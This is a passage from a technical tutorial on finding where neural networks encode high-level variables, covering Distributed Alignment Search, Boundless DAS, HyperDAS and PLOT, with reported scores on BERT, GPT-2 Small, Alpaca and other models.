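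### Entailment in BERT

The second study uses Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a single word, where one word is more general than the other. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. In about half the pairs, a negation reverses the relation. For example, "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". A short program solves the task by finding the relation between the two words, checking for a negation, and reversing the relation if there is one.

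Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 of these pairs until it made no errors on either the training pairs or new ones. They then compared three high-level models. The first has one variable for negation and one for lexical entailment, which is true if the first sentence's word entails the second's. The second has only the entailment variable, and the third stores only the identity of one of the two words.

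Swapping a word takes more care than swapping a random vector. If the base input pairs "taxi" with "car" and the swap replaces "taxi" with "tree", the high-level model gives no clear label. The researchers therefore inserted only words more general or more specific than the word that stays.

The search covered only one token, a special marker at the start of the input that BERT's classifier uses to compute its answer, because a rotation over all tokens would have been too large. The table gives the IIA for that token's 768-dimensional activation in layers 7, 9 and 11.

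| High-level model | Layer | 64 dimensions per variable | 128 dimensions | 256 dimensions | Nearest neuron-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment | 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Negation and entailment | 9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Negation and entailment | 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Entailment only | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Entailment only | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
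| Entailment only | 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One word | 7 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| One word | 9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| One word | 11 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the two-variable model fits perfectly. In layer 7 it scores much lower than entailment alone, which suggests that negation was the harder variable to swap there. The nearest neuron-aligned maps all score at chance. The paper's row for brute-force search has the same nine numbers as the row for the equality network. This looks like a copying error, so the row can't be used for comparison.

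Training scores are weaker evidence here than in the equality study. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space requires fitting 131,072 free parameters, and the researchers had 24,000 training swaps for the two-variable model and 10,000 for each of the others. They plotted accuracy on held-out swaps over the course of training, but the scores in their tables come from the training swaps.

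In the equality network, the model that stores a single object scores no better than chance, but in BERT, the model that stores a single word reaches 0.96 in the same layer where entailment reaches 1.00. Entailment scores higher, but the gap is small enough to leave doubt about what the subspace contains.

### Looking inside the subspace

A subspace can pass the test for a variable that the network has not computed yet. The simplest example is the equality network's input. If the experimenter copies the first two objects of (D, E, F, F) into (A, A, B, C), the network receives (D, E, B, C) and outputs "True", which is the correct label after swapping the left equality. The network makes no mistakes, so the same holds for every pair of inputs. The IIA is therefore 1.00 at the input, before any comparison has taken place, because the copied objects contain everything the comparison will need.

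The perfect score in layer 1 of the 16-neuron network could have the same explanation. Each equality gets 8 of the 16 dimensions there, and each pair of objects takes up 8 of the 16 input numbers.

Geiger and colleagues therefore tested whether an aligned subspace can be split into the things that the variable compares. They keep the learned subspace fixed and train a second rotation inside it. Let $R_1$ contain the $r$ rows that span the subspace, as before, and let $Q$ be an orthogonal $r \times r$ matrix. If $Q_1$ is the first half of the rows of $Q$, the new intervention is

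$$h^* = h_b + R_1^\top Q_1^\top Q_1 R_1 (h_s - h_b).$$

It swaps only half of the original subspace. The training labels now come from the model that stores one object or one word. A high score means the swapped half can replace that item while the rest of the activation still supplies the other item.

The split works almost perfectly for entailment in BERT. The second search reaches 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 inside the layer 9 subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, respectively. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the apparent representation of entailment is a "data structure" that holds two words.

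An example shows why this is evidence against a stored relation. Suppose the base compares "mammal" with "dog" and the source compares "organism" with "animal", both without negation. The first word doesn't entail the second in either pair. If the subspace held only that relation, copying part of it from the source couldn't change the base's answer to "entails", because neither run contains that relation. But if the subspace holds the words, replacing "dog" with "animal" makes later layers compare "mammal" with "animal", and the answer becomes "entails". Swapping the whole subspace copies both words, so later layers produce the source's answer, which explains the perfect score for entailment.

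The conclusion that the subspace stores each word's identity goes slightly beyond what the test shows. The labels depend only on which word is more general, and the swaps use only words for which this is clear. A subspace that stored only how general each word is might also pass. In either case, the network has not yet compared the two words at this point.

The second search shows again that a first search can miss a better subspace. With 64 dimensions, the search for one word scored 0.94 when it could use the whole layer and 0.97 when restricted to the entailment subspace. With 128 dimensions, the scores were 0.93 and 0.97. The wider search could have found any subspace available to the restricted one, so it should have scored at least as well.

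The split fails in the equality network, where searching for the first object inside the left-equality subspace of layer 1 gives 0.50 or 0.51 at every size. Geiger and colleagues infer that the network encodes an abstract relation instead of storing the objects. But this result adds little, because the subspace is part of the layer, and the search over the whole layer had already failed to find the first object. Sutter and colleagues passed 1,280,000 inputs through their copy of the network and found that no two produced the same activation, so despite the failed searches, the identity of the first object seems to survive in some form that a linear swap can't isolate.

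The smallest subspaces give better evidence that the network has compared the two objects. In the 16-neuron network, a single dimension per equality reaches an IIA of 0.88, and one number can hardly store both objects separately.

That number could, however, measure how far apart the two objects are, with zero meaning that they match, rather than just whether they match. The tutorial includes a network that Geiger built by hand in the same way as the one for the four-input circuit, with four neurons for the differences between the left pair's coordinates and four for the right pair's. Swapping these groups gave the correct label in all 2,048 trials, although the neurons record how the objects differ as well as whether they do. The high-level model has only two values for each equality, so it treats every nonzero difference as "not equal". A perfect IIA can't show whether the network does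 the same.

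## Choosing or learning the size of the subspace

Geiger and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions before each search in the equality network and in BERT, and the score depended on the number they chose. A researcher can use a single dimension, try several sizes, or let the search learn the size along with the rotation.

A subspace that is too small leaves some of the variable's old value in place, while one that is too large also replaces information that should have stayed as it was in the base. Both errors lower IIA in the AND network when we swap $V_1$ in all sixteen pairs. With zero dimensions, the swap does nothing, and the base's own answer matches the label in 12 pairs, an IIA of 0.75. With the correct single dimension, IIA is 1.00. With two dimensions, the swap copies the whole activation, including the source's second input, and IIA falls back to 0.75.

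The second error would go undetected if every source had the same second input as its base, because copying the whole activation would then score 1.00 and two dimensions would look as good as one. A subspace can also contain directions that don't affect the result of any swap, because base and source barely differ along them or because later layers don't use them. A high score with 200 dimensions therefore doesn't mean that the variable needs all 200.

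Using a one-dimensional subspace tests the most specific hypothesis, and the result is the easiest to inspect because it has one weight per neuron. One dimension suits yes/no variables, but a low score is hard to interpret because even a yes/no variable may take up more than one direction.

A sweep over several sizes shows where accuracy levels off, but each size requires its own search. A larger subspace also makes it easier to fit the training data. An $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space has $r(d-r)$ free parameters. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,095 for a single direction, about 800,000 for 5% of the space and 4.2 million for half of it. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore matters more as the subspace grows.

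### Boundaries that gradient descent can move

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS to learn the size of the subspace. A whole number of dimensions can't change by a small amount, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. Boundless DAS replaces it with boundaries that can take any value between 0 and $d$. The method numbers the rotated coordinates and gives each variable those between two boundaries. Requiring these coordinates to be adjacent doesn't restrict which directions a variable can use, because the rotation can put any direction in any position.

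For a block between boundaries $a$ and $b$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-a}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The first factor is close to 1 well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 well below the upper one, so their product is large only inside the block. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharp the edges are. With boundaries at 0 and 3, the weights are as follows.

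| Coordinate | Temperature 50 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

During training, the swap sets coordinate $i$ to $(1-m_i)$ times its base value plus $m_i$ times its source value. With one source, this is the earlier formula $h^* = h_b + R^\top D R\,(h_s - h_b)$, except that the diagonal of $D$ now holds the weights $m_i$ instead of zeros and ones. If several variables change at once, the swap weights each variable's source value by that variable's mask and gives the base value the remaining weight.

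A partial swap can produce values that no input produces. If the AND network's first rotated coordinate is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, a swap with weight 0.64 sets it to 0.64, although real inputs only give 0 or 1. Unlike a complete swap, a partial one also depends on the choice of axes inside the subspace, because a direction near the edge of the block is swapped less than one in the middle.

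Wu and colleagues therefore lower the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training, then set every weight to 0 or 1 for evaluation. This last step is necessary because a coordinate very close to a boundary, like the third one in the table, keeps a fractional weight even at a temperature of 0.1. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* still used the same schedule in 2026.

A starting temperature of 50 makes sense for a wide block. At a single edge, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 220 coordinates at temperature 50, and over less than half a coordinate at 0.1. When the edge is wide, moving a boundary slightly changes the weights of many coordinates, so the gradient depends on directions some distance from the boundary. But at temperature 50, even the middle of a 100-coordinate block has a weight of only 0.53, and a block of three never exceeds 0.26. This puts narrow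 blocks at a disadvantage early on, because the search can't fully swap a few dimensions until late in training.

### What the method saves

Wu and colleagues give the complexity of DAS as $O(n \times m)$ and that of Boundless DAS as $O(m)$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions at the site and $m$ is the number of variables. These expressions count training runs rather than arithmetic operations. Trying every size in a 1,024-dimensional activation would take 1,024 runs of DAS per variable, while Boundless DAS takes one.

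In practice nobody would try every size. Doubling the size from 1 to 1,024 takes eleven runs, which is the fairer comparison with one Boundless run, though it could miss a size that matters. A Boundless run also trains more parameters. A search for an 8-dimensional subspace of that activation trains only eight rows of the rotation, or 8,192 numbers. Boundless DAS trains the full matrix of about a million, because the rows it will keep aren't known in advance.

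In their experiments, Wu and colleagues also simplified the method by forcing all the variables in a high-level model to have the same width, although the formula allows different widths. If one variable needs one dimension and another needs fifty, a search that satisfies both must give each at least fifty. The learned width then doesn't show how many dimensions the smaller variable needs.

### Where the boundaries settle

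To see how the widths change during training, Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs from their study of how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, decides whether a price lies in a given range. They counted a run as successful if its width was still above zero at the end of training. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. IIA rose quickly and then stayed stable while the subspace kept shrinking, so the dimensions the search removed were unnecessary.

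It makes sense for the subspace to shrink to zero dimensions at a site that isn't involved in the task. A swap there can't produce the right changes, and if it disturbs the output, the loss is lowest with no swap.

The names of the two groups can be misleading, because "success" here means only that some width survived. Width can also survive a failed search. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the two failed searches for a carry ended with 52.2% and 51.3% of the space. Wu and colleagues also did not report a sweep over fixed sizes at the same sites, so their curves show that accuracy held up as the subspace shrank, but not whether ten dimensions, or one, would have worked as well.

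The final width also depends on the loss. The objective in *Interpretability at Scale* is cross-entropy alone, so training moves a boundary inward only if that improves the output after the swap, and directions that make no difference can stay. Later studies added a term for the boundary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) penalized width directly and allowed at most 128 candidate dimensions. It searched Pythia models for the information that separates low-frequency from high-frequency inputs, and reached an IIA of 1.0 with about 29 dimensions in the smallest model, Pythia-70m (5.7% of the activation), and about 12 in Pythia-1.4b (0.6%). Swapping from low to high and from high to low gave widths within four dimensions of each other in every model, which suggests that the numbers are at least repeatable. However, they were found under one particular penalty, and a heavier penalty could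 have given smaller widths.

### What a wide subspace still tells us

Other searches ended with much wider subspaces. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied Boundless DAS to GPT-2 Small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which answers a criticism of subspace swaps. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should name Mary as the receiver.

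One variable was whether the repeated name came first in the sentence. Boundless DAS assigned it about 114 of the 768 dimensions (14.88%) at one attention site. Another variable was the correct name, which was assigned about 360 dimensions (46.87%) at a site one layer later. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary DAS with one dimension for the repeated name's position and 20 for the correct name.

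For the position variable, Boundless DAS learned a wider subspace than necessary, since a single direction performed about equally well. The wider subspace was also less informative about the network. The weights of the one-dimensional solution were concentrated in the attention heads that mattered most when the researchers left heads out one at a time, while the weights from Boundless DAS differed much less between heads.

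The result for the name is harder to interpret because Boundless DAS did better than the 20-dimensional search, so some of the extra dimensions may be useful. But the search started at 384 dimensions, half the space, and ended only 24 lower, even though the loss included a boundary term with twice the weight of the main one. The ordinary searches reportedly used 200 training pairs, batches of 20 and ten passes through the data, which is only 100 updates. If the Boundless runs were equally short, the boundary may not have had time to settle. The two carry searches also ended close to half the space. Widths this close to the starting point are weak evidence of how many dimensions a variable occupies.

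Even so, what a wide subspace leaves out can be informative. At the attention output where the 20-dimensional search for the name reached an IIA of 13%, copying the entire activation from the source scored 0%, so the learned division mattered. If copying everything had scored just as well, a subspace covering half the space would have shown little more than that the information passes through that site.

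Swapping a wider subspace is also more likely to change the network's answers by chance. Suppose a variable lies along one direction, and the base and source activations differ only along it. Swapping a random $r$-dimensional subspace then moves the activation, on average, a fraction $r/d$ of the way from the base's value to the source's. This is 5% for a subspace that covers 5% of the space, but nearly half for one that covers 47%, which could be enough to change some answers without any training. A learned subspace is therefore fairly compared with a random one of the same width.

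A researcher who has found a wide subspace can also try to narrow it. The nested search that Geiger and colleagues used on BERT's entailment subspace works for this too, if it keeps the labels from the first search. If ten dimensions give the same accuracy as 360, the other 350 were unnecessary. If accuracy falls steadily as dimensions are removed, the variable may be spread across many dimensions, or the subspace may hold several quantities from which later layers compute the variable.

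### Assigning coordinates one at a time

A search can learn a separate weight for every rotated coordinate instead of moving the edges of a block. This changes the path that training takes, because a coordinate can enter or leave the subspace without a boundary having to reach it. The available subspaces are the same, since a rotation can always gather the chosen coordinates into one block.

With several variables, the weights become an assignment matrix with a row for each rotated coordinate, a column for each variable, and an extra column for coordinates that no swap changes. Each row contains a single 1. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) used this design, which came from a 2024 study of recurrent networks by Csordás and colleagues. For each coordinate, the search learns a score for every column, adds random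 noise to the scores, and picks the column with the highest result. It therefore swaps each coordinate completely or not at all, but computes gradients as if the choice were gradual. A penalty pushes coordinates toward the extra column. Variables can have different sizes, and the activations never contain the partly swapped values that Boundless DAS produces.

Momeni and colleagues tested the method on a small recurrent network that repeats English words. They hypothesized that each position in a word has its own subspace in the network's 256-dimensional state, so swapping one subspace should replace one speech sound and leave the rest of the word unchanged. When the original and altered sequences were both real words, the network produced the right sequence 57% of the time, or 70% when each variable covered two neighbouring positions. A different edit, which adds a vector for the new sound,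 subtracts one for the old sound and scales the difference according to position, succeeded more than 99% of the time. The search learned the subspace sizes, so a badly chosen fixed size can't explain the gap. More likely, this network doesn't store positions in separate linear subspaces, and no choice of size would fix that.

### Dividing the whole space without a hypothesis

All these methods need a high-level model to supply the labels. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) look for subspaces using only the activations. Their method, neighbour distance minimization, uses the observation that many features exclude one another. The previous token, for example, can't be both "the" and "under". If each group of alternatives has its own subspace, activations projected onto that subspace should lie along a few lines,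 and each projected activation should have a close neighbour. If a subspace mixes two groups, the combinations fill more of the space and the nearest neighbours are farther away.

The method divides the rotated space into subspaces $s = 1, \dots, S$ and trains the rotation to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big),$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the $n$-th activation in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour within that subspace. The sizes come from merging. Training starts with many small subspaces of equal size, and the method regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of them, which measures how much the contents of one reveal about the other. Pairs above a threshold become one subspace, and training continues until no pair exceeds it.

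In a toy network that packs two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. Each group occupied only five dimensions, but the method gave each one six because it has to assign every dimension to some subspace. The subspace sizes it finds therefore aren't minimal either.

Huang and Hahn tested GPT-2 Small on five pieces of information that earlier circuit studies had located. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, with 0 for an even spread and values near 1 for an effect confined to one subspace. The average over the tests and three ways of scaling the effect was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation with subspaces of the same sizes. The effect was most concentrated for the previous token, at about 0.9. It was less concentrated for the repeated name in the same kind of sentence about Mary and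 John, at 0.50 before scaling, which is below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory.

They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as one in which Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can then answer from memory ("Physics") or from the prompt ("Literature"). In a layer of 1,536 dimensions, a 256-dimensional subspace affected only the route from memory, and a 64-dimensional subspace affected only the route from the prompt.

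This gives researchers candidate subspaces whose sizes don't depend on a particular high-level model, though they do depend on the merging threshold. Researchers still need interchange interventions to find out what each subspace does. The partition is also coarse, because merging started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions. A yes/no variable that occupies one or two directions would share its subspace with at least thirty other directions.

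## Finding the layer and the token position

DAS learns a subspace at one site, so a researcher must choose a layer and a token position before training. Boundless DAS also learns the size of the subspace, but the researcher still has to choose the site. The equality network had only three layers and no tokens, and the search in BERT covered a single token. A 32-layer model running on an 80-token prompt has 2,560 sites in the residual stream alone.

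The usual approach is a sweep, which trains a separate search at each of many sites and arranges the IIA scores in a grid of layers by token positions. Nobody covers the whole grid. Wu and colleagues searched every fifth layer of Alpaca, only at the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, with three random seeds per site. *MIB* covers every layer but only a few hand-picked positions, such as the letter of the correct option and the last token. Even on this reduced grid, Muratore and Mathis needed 52 to 96 training runs for each combination of model and variable, and 1,188 runs in all. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) avoided a position sweep in GPT-2 XL by using a rule of thumb, swapping at the tokens that name the entity up to layer 24 and at the last token after that.

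### Reading the grid

A site gets a high score if its activation contains the information the variable depends on and later computation still uses that information from there. Suppose a model reads a city's name and has to give its country at the end of the prompt. The score at the city's name may fall in late layers even if the information is still there, because attention has already copied it to the last token and later layers no longer use it from the city's name. The grid then shows scores falling at one position while they rise at a later one. Muratore and Mathis found this pattern on multiple-choice questions, where early layers scored best at the answer's letter and late layers at the last token.

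The first layer with a high score may not be the one that computes the variable, because swapping the values the variable is computed from has the same effect as swapping the variable itself. This happened with the two words in BERT. A low score doesn't rule out the variable either. If two tokens hold copies of it, swapping one leaves the other in place, so a sweep that edits one position at a time may miss both.

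At the last token, the answer itself eventually replaces the variable. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced this by copying the entire last-token activation from source to base, one layer at a time. In early layers, the models kept the base answer. Further up, they gave the answer found in the base at the source's position, and in the last layers they gave the source's own answer. The transition came in layers 18–21 of 28 in one model and 22–25 of 36 in another. In Bao's multiple-choice example, the base answer is C and the source answer is F, the second of the source's options. Copying at later and later layers would first give C, then B, the second of the base's options, and finally F.

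In a DAS grid, the corresponding sign is that the score for position drops in late layers while the score for the answer token stays high. Swapping whole activations can show this pattern too early, because a trained subspace may still separate position from answer in a layer where copying the whole activation transfers both.

How researchers summarize the grid can change which method looks better. For the answer token on *MIB*'s simple multiple-choice questions, averaging the best position's score in each layer gives 95% for DAS and 61% for copying the whole activation. In the best layer, copying the whole activation reaches 100% and DAS 97%. A high score in the best layer shows only that the answer passes through a site where little else matters to the output. The average shows how often a method can isolate the answer, though it also includes layers where the variable may not exist yet.

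A sweep always has a best-scoring layer and token position, even if none of the combinations scores well. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, two searches for a carry both selected layer 7, just before the model computes the digit in question, but both searches failed, so their agreement on a site meant little.

A position before the relevant text can serve as a control for the grid. In models like Alpaca, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the token before a price can't contain anything about that price. Wu and colleagues ran the full search there and expected no alignment. A high score would have meant that the search could produce the right outputs without finding the variable. This control works only for variables that depend on the later text. The token before the price could still hold the price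 range, because the prompt states the range first. The control isn't available in BERT, where every token can draw on the whole input.

### Matching positions in inputs of different length

If the base and source prompts come from the same template and every slot takes one token, the fifth token of one prompt corresponds to the fifth token of the other. But one city's name may take three tokens and another's only one, which shifts the position of every token after the name.

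The strictest solution is to discard pairs whose tokens don't line up. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares five-word sentence openings and requires every word boundary to fall at the same token in both. Openings with the same total number of tokens can still be misaligned, because a longer word early on can offset a shorter one later. This requirement, along with checks on the model's answers and on how well the activations could be reconstructed, left 252 of 1,984 pairs.

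Researchers can keep more pairs if they match tokens by role. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, matches tokens such as the last one before a particular line of the prompt, whatever their position. *MIB* lets a site be "the token of the correct option", whose index changes from question to question. This site depends on the correct answer, so the experimenter supplies information that the network had to work out.

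Swapping a whole span requires a rule for every token in it. If the base span has $m$ tokens and the source span has $n$, *RouteVerify* (2026) gives base token $j$, counting from zero, the activation of source token

$$\left\lfloor \frac{j(n-1)}{m-1} + \frac{1}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

For seven base tokens and four source tokens, this gives source positions 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The ends match and the order is preserved, but some source tokens appear twice. The rule is a convention, and *RouteVerify* doesn't claim that the matched tokens mean the same thing.

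### HyperDAS: learning which tokens to pair

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens. This network is called a hypernetwork because its output configures another computation, and it takes a written description of the variable as input. In the paper's example, the description is "the country of a city", the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". If the swap succeeds, the model answers "France".

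1. The hypernetwork, a transformer with eight blocks, reads the description. Cross-attention layers in each block also give it access to the target model's activations, from every layer of both the base run and the source run. It condenses all this into one vector.
2. At one chosen layer of the target model, it scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, by comparing the two activations with that vector. Each base token also gets a score for being left alone.
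3. It uses the same vector to adjust the subspace.
4. The swap then replaces the contents of that subspace at the selected base tokens, and training adjusts only the hypernetwork and the subspace.

During training, the pairing is gradual. The scores for base token $i$ become weights that add up to 1: $g_{ij}$ for source token $j$, and $g_{i0}$ for no change. The swap takes its new value from the mixture

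$$\tilde h_i = g_{i0}\, h_{b,i} + \sum_j g_{ij}\, h_{s,j}.$$

The subspace starts from a matrix $R_0$ that all concepts share. The hypernetwork produces a vector $v$ and reflects the rows of $R_0$ in the hyperplane perpendicular to it, an operation known as a Householder transformation:

$$R_1 = R_0\left(I - \frac{2\,v v^\top}{v^\top v}\right).$$

In two dimensions, the reflection defined by $v = (1, -1)$ swaps the axes, so the row (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows of $R_1$ stay orthonormal.

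The reflection also limits how much the subspaces can differ. It doesn't move anything perpendicular to $v$, and at least 127 dimensions of a 128-dimensional subspace are perpendicular to $v$. The subspaces for two concepts therefore share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ cluster by attribute and suggest that this clustering is how the method separates attributes. If so, the separation depends on one or two dimensions, unless the choice of tokens also helps separate them. Because $v$ depends on both runs, the subspace can change from one pair of inputs to the next, whereas DAS has to find one subspace that works for all pairs.

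The mixture allows solutions that no ordinary swap could carry out, such as copying one source token into most of the base prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore added a sparsity loss, which penalizes any source token whose weights over all base tokens add up to more than 1. The penalty's strength rises from 0 to 1.5 over the second half of training. For evaluation, they snap the matrix to one-to-one pairs, keeping a pair only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column. In one comparison, models trained with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much all scored about 94% with gradual weights, but the first and last failed after snapping. Without the loss, one source token had spread over most of the base prompt, and with too much, the method had blended all the source activations.

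### What HyperDAS gained, and how

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B with RAVEL, whose main score averages the success rates for changing the intended attribute of an entity and for leaving its other attributes alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS fixed at the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS raised the score from 67 to 82 for cities and from 77 to 96 for verbs, but only from 74.8 to 75.3 for Nobel laureates.

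One pass through the training data for one attribute took about 2.4 times as much compute as the baseline, which is less than running the baseline at three positions. But HyperDAS doesn't choose the layer, so Sun and colleagues still swept over layers.

The tokens the method selected are less convincing as locations of the variable. For three-token city names, it took information from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but tended to insert it at the second-to-last token in the base prompt. If a model keeps a city's country at the last token of its name, a swap should put the new country there too. Sun and colleagues trained a symmetric version by randomly changing the order in which the two activations enter the scoring step. This version tended to select the last token in both prompts, but the average score fell to 76.9, less than a point above the baseline. Most of the drop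 came from verbs, where the score fell from 96 to 63, while the score on cities rose from 82 to 84.

Training one hypernetwork on all five types of entity widened the gap. The original version scored 80.7, but the symmetric version fell to 54.8. An intervention that does nothing scores 50, because it never changes the intended attribute and always preserves the others. The symmetric version came close to this, changing the intended attribute in only 12% of cases and preserving the others in 98%, averaged over the five types.

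The layer-by-layer results raise the same doubt. The method took information from the entity's name at every layer examined, but at layer 29 it often inserted that information at punctuation in JSON prompts, where nobody had previously found attributes stored. At layer 7, it sometimes inserted the information at the marker that begins the text. No token precedes that marker, so its activation is the same for every prompt and can't hold the country of any city. Information inserted at the marker can still reach later tokens, so a successful swap there changes the model's answer without replacing an existing variable.

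Sun and colleagues also had to block a shortcut. Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the description specifies latitude. The correct output is still "Austria". A hypernetwork with access to the whole base run can detect that the prompt is about the country and make no swap, which gives perfect isolation without separating latitude from any other attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the mention of the attribute and every token after it from the hypernetwork, during both cross-attention and token selection.

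Ablations on cities suggest that the remaining access to the two runs matters. Removing cross-attention lowered the score from 82.4 to 76.1, mainly because the swap disturbed other attributes more often. The method may need context to find the right tokens, or it may adapt each edit to the pair of runs, but the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### PLOT: narrowing the sites before training

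*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) compares sites by how swaps at each one change the network's outputs, before training any subspace. If a site holds a variable, swapping there should change the network's outputs in the same pattern as swapping the variable changes the high-level model's outputs. Measuring this pattern takes only forward passes.

1. For each high-level variable $i$ and each candidate site $j$, run swaps on the same set of input pairs and record how the output changes. Collect these changes into two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_j$, the effect signatures.
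2. Match variables to sites by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each variable has an equal amount of mass to distribute, and sending mass to a site costs more the more their signatures differ. The result is a table of weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that minimizes $\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert^2$, plus a term that spreads the weights out and speeds up the computation.
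3. Test the highest-weighted sites on a separate set of pairs and keep the best one for each variable.
4. Split that site into smaller parts and match again, or train DAS there. Score the final intervention on held-out pairs.

Ordinary optimal transport also fixes how much mass each site receives, so even irrelevant sites must receive some. Chang and colleagues relax this requirement when most sites are likely to be irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, they matched two variables from multiple-choice questions, the correct option's position and its letter, to 26 layers. The ordinary version selected layer 6 for the position variable in all five repetitions, but copying the activation there never produced the right answer. The relaxed version selected layer 17 or 19, where copying produced the right answer in 69 to 78% of cases.

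The comparison between PLOT and full DAS sweeps covers three tasks. The "PLOT alone" column shows results for interventions without a learned rotation, either on groups of neurons or on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

| Task | Full DAS | PLOT, then DAS | PLOT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 0.997 in 184 s | not tested | 0.993 in 4 s |
| Adding 4-bit numbers | 0.991 in 55 s | 0.991 in 15 s | 0.936 in 20 s |
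| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 0.896 in 510 min | 0.875 in 25 min | 0.861 in 68 min |

For addition, the sites were the four successive states of a small recurrent network, and the variables were three carries. PLOT matched each carry to the state where it should first appear, and DAS then learned the same subspaces as in the full sweep. For multiple choice, the full sweep trained 520 rotations, one for each combination of two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes. PLOT reduced that to 20. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for position and stayed at 87% for the answer letter.

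The equality result is further evidence that the original DAS study missed better groups of neurons. The best neuron-aligned map in that study scored 0.73, while PLOT reached 0.993 with small groups of individual neurons. The comparison is loose, though, because the network in the PLOT test drew its inputs from only 100 fixed objects, and PLOT can also scale a swap up or down.

Optimal transport may contribute less than the two-stage design. On the multiple-choice task without DAS, Chang and colleagues replaced transport with the plain IIA of a swap at each site, which scored 85.3% in 24 minutes. Transport scored 83.3% in 49 minutes with the default signatures and 86.2% in 41 minutes with another kind. With either method, the coarse stage tests a layer by copying its whole activation, so it could reject a layer where a variable is easy to isolate in a subspace but copying everything also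 transfers something that makes the answer wrong.

Chang and colleagues searched only the last token of the multiple-choice prompts, so their experiment doesn't test the choice of position. *PLOT-DAS*, an independent entry to the *MIB* leaderboard, added a stage that picks positions within the chosen layers. It trained two to six sites per task and variable, compared with 72 in a full sweep, and its scores were within DAS's seed-to-seed variation on 5 of 11 combinations. One of its best scores, 99.9% for the answer to science questions, came from a site that PLOT had not picked, where the benchmark's software copied the whole activation by default. The trained subspaces scored between 4% and 79%. On the sentences about Mary and John, which *MIB* scores by squared error (lower is better), the entry scored 5.16 for the repeated name and 16.0 for its position, slightly better than the 5.39 and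 16.19 that Muratore and Mathis measured with no intervention.

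## Running the search on models with billions of parameters

A sweep trains a new subspace at every site, so the compute and memory needed for each search limit how much of a large model a researcher can cover. The rotation needs more memory at wider sites, and every training step also runs the frozen model.

### The size of the rotation

The number of entries in a full rotation matrix is the square of the site's width. The table gives the numbers for two sites in Alpaca and one in BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Training memory covers the matrix in 32-bit numbers, its gradient, and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each entry.

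| Site | Width | Entries in a full rotation | Training memory | Entries for 16 dimensions | Entries for one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one token | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 0.27 GB | 65,536 | 4,096 |
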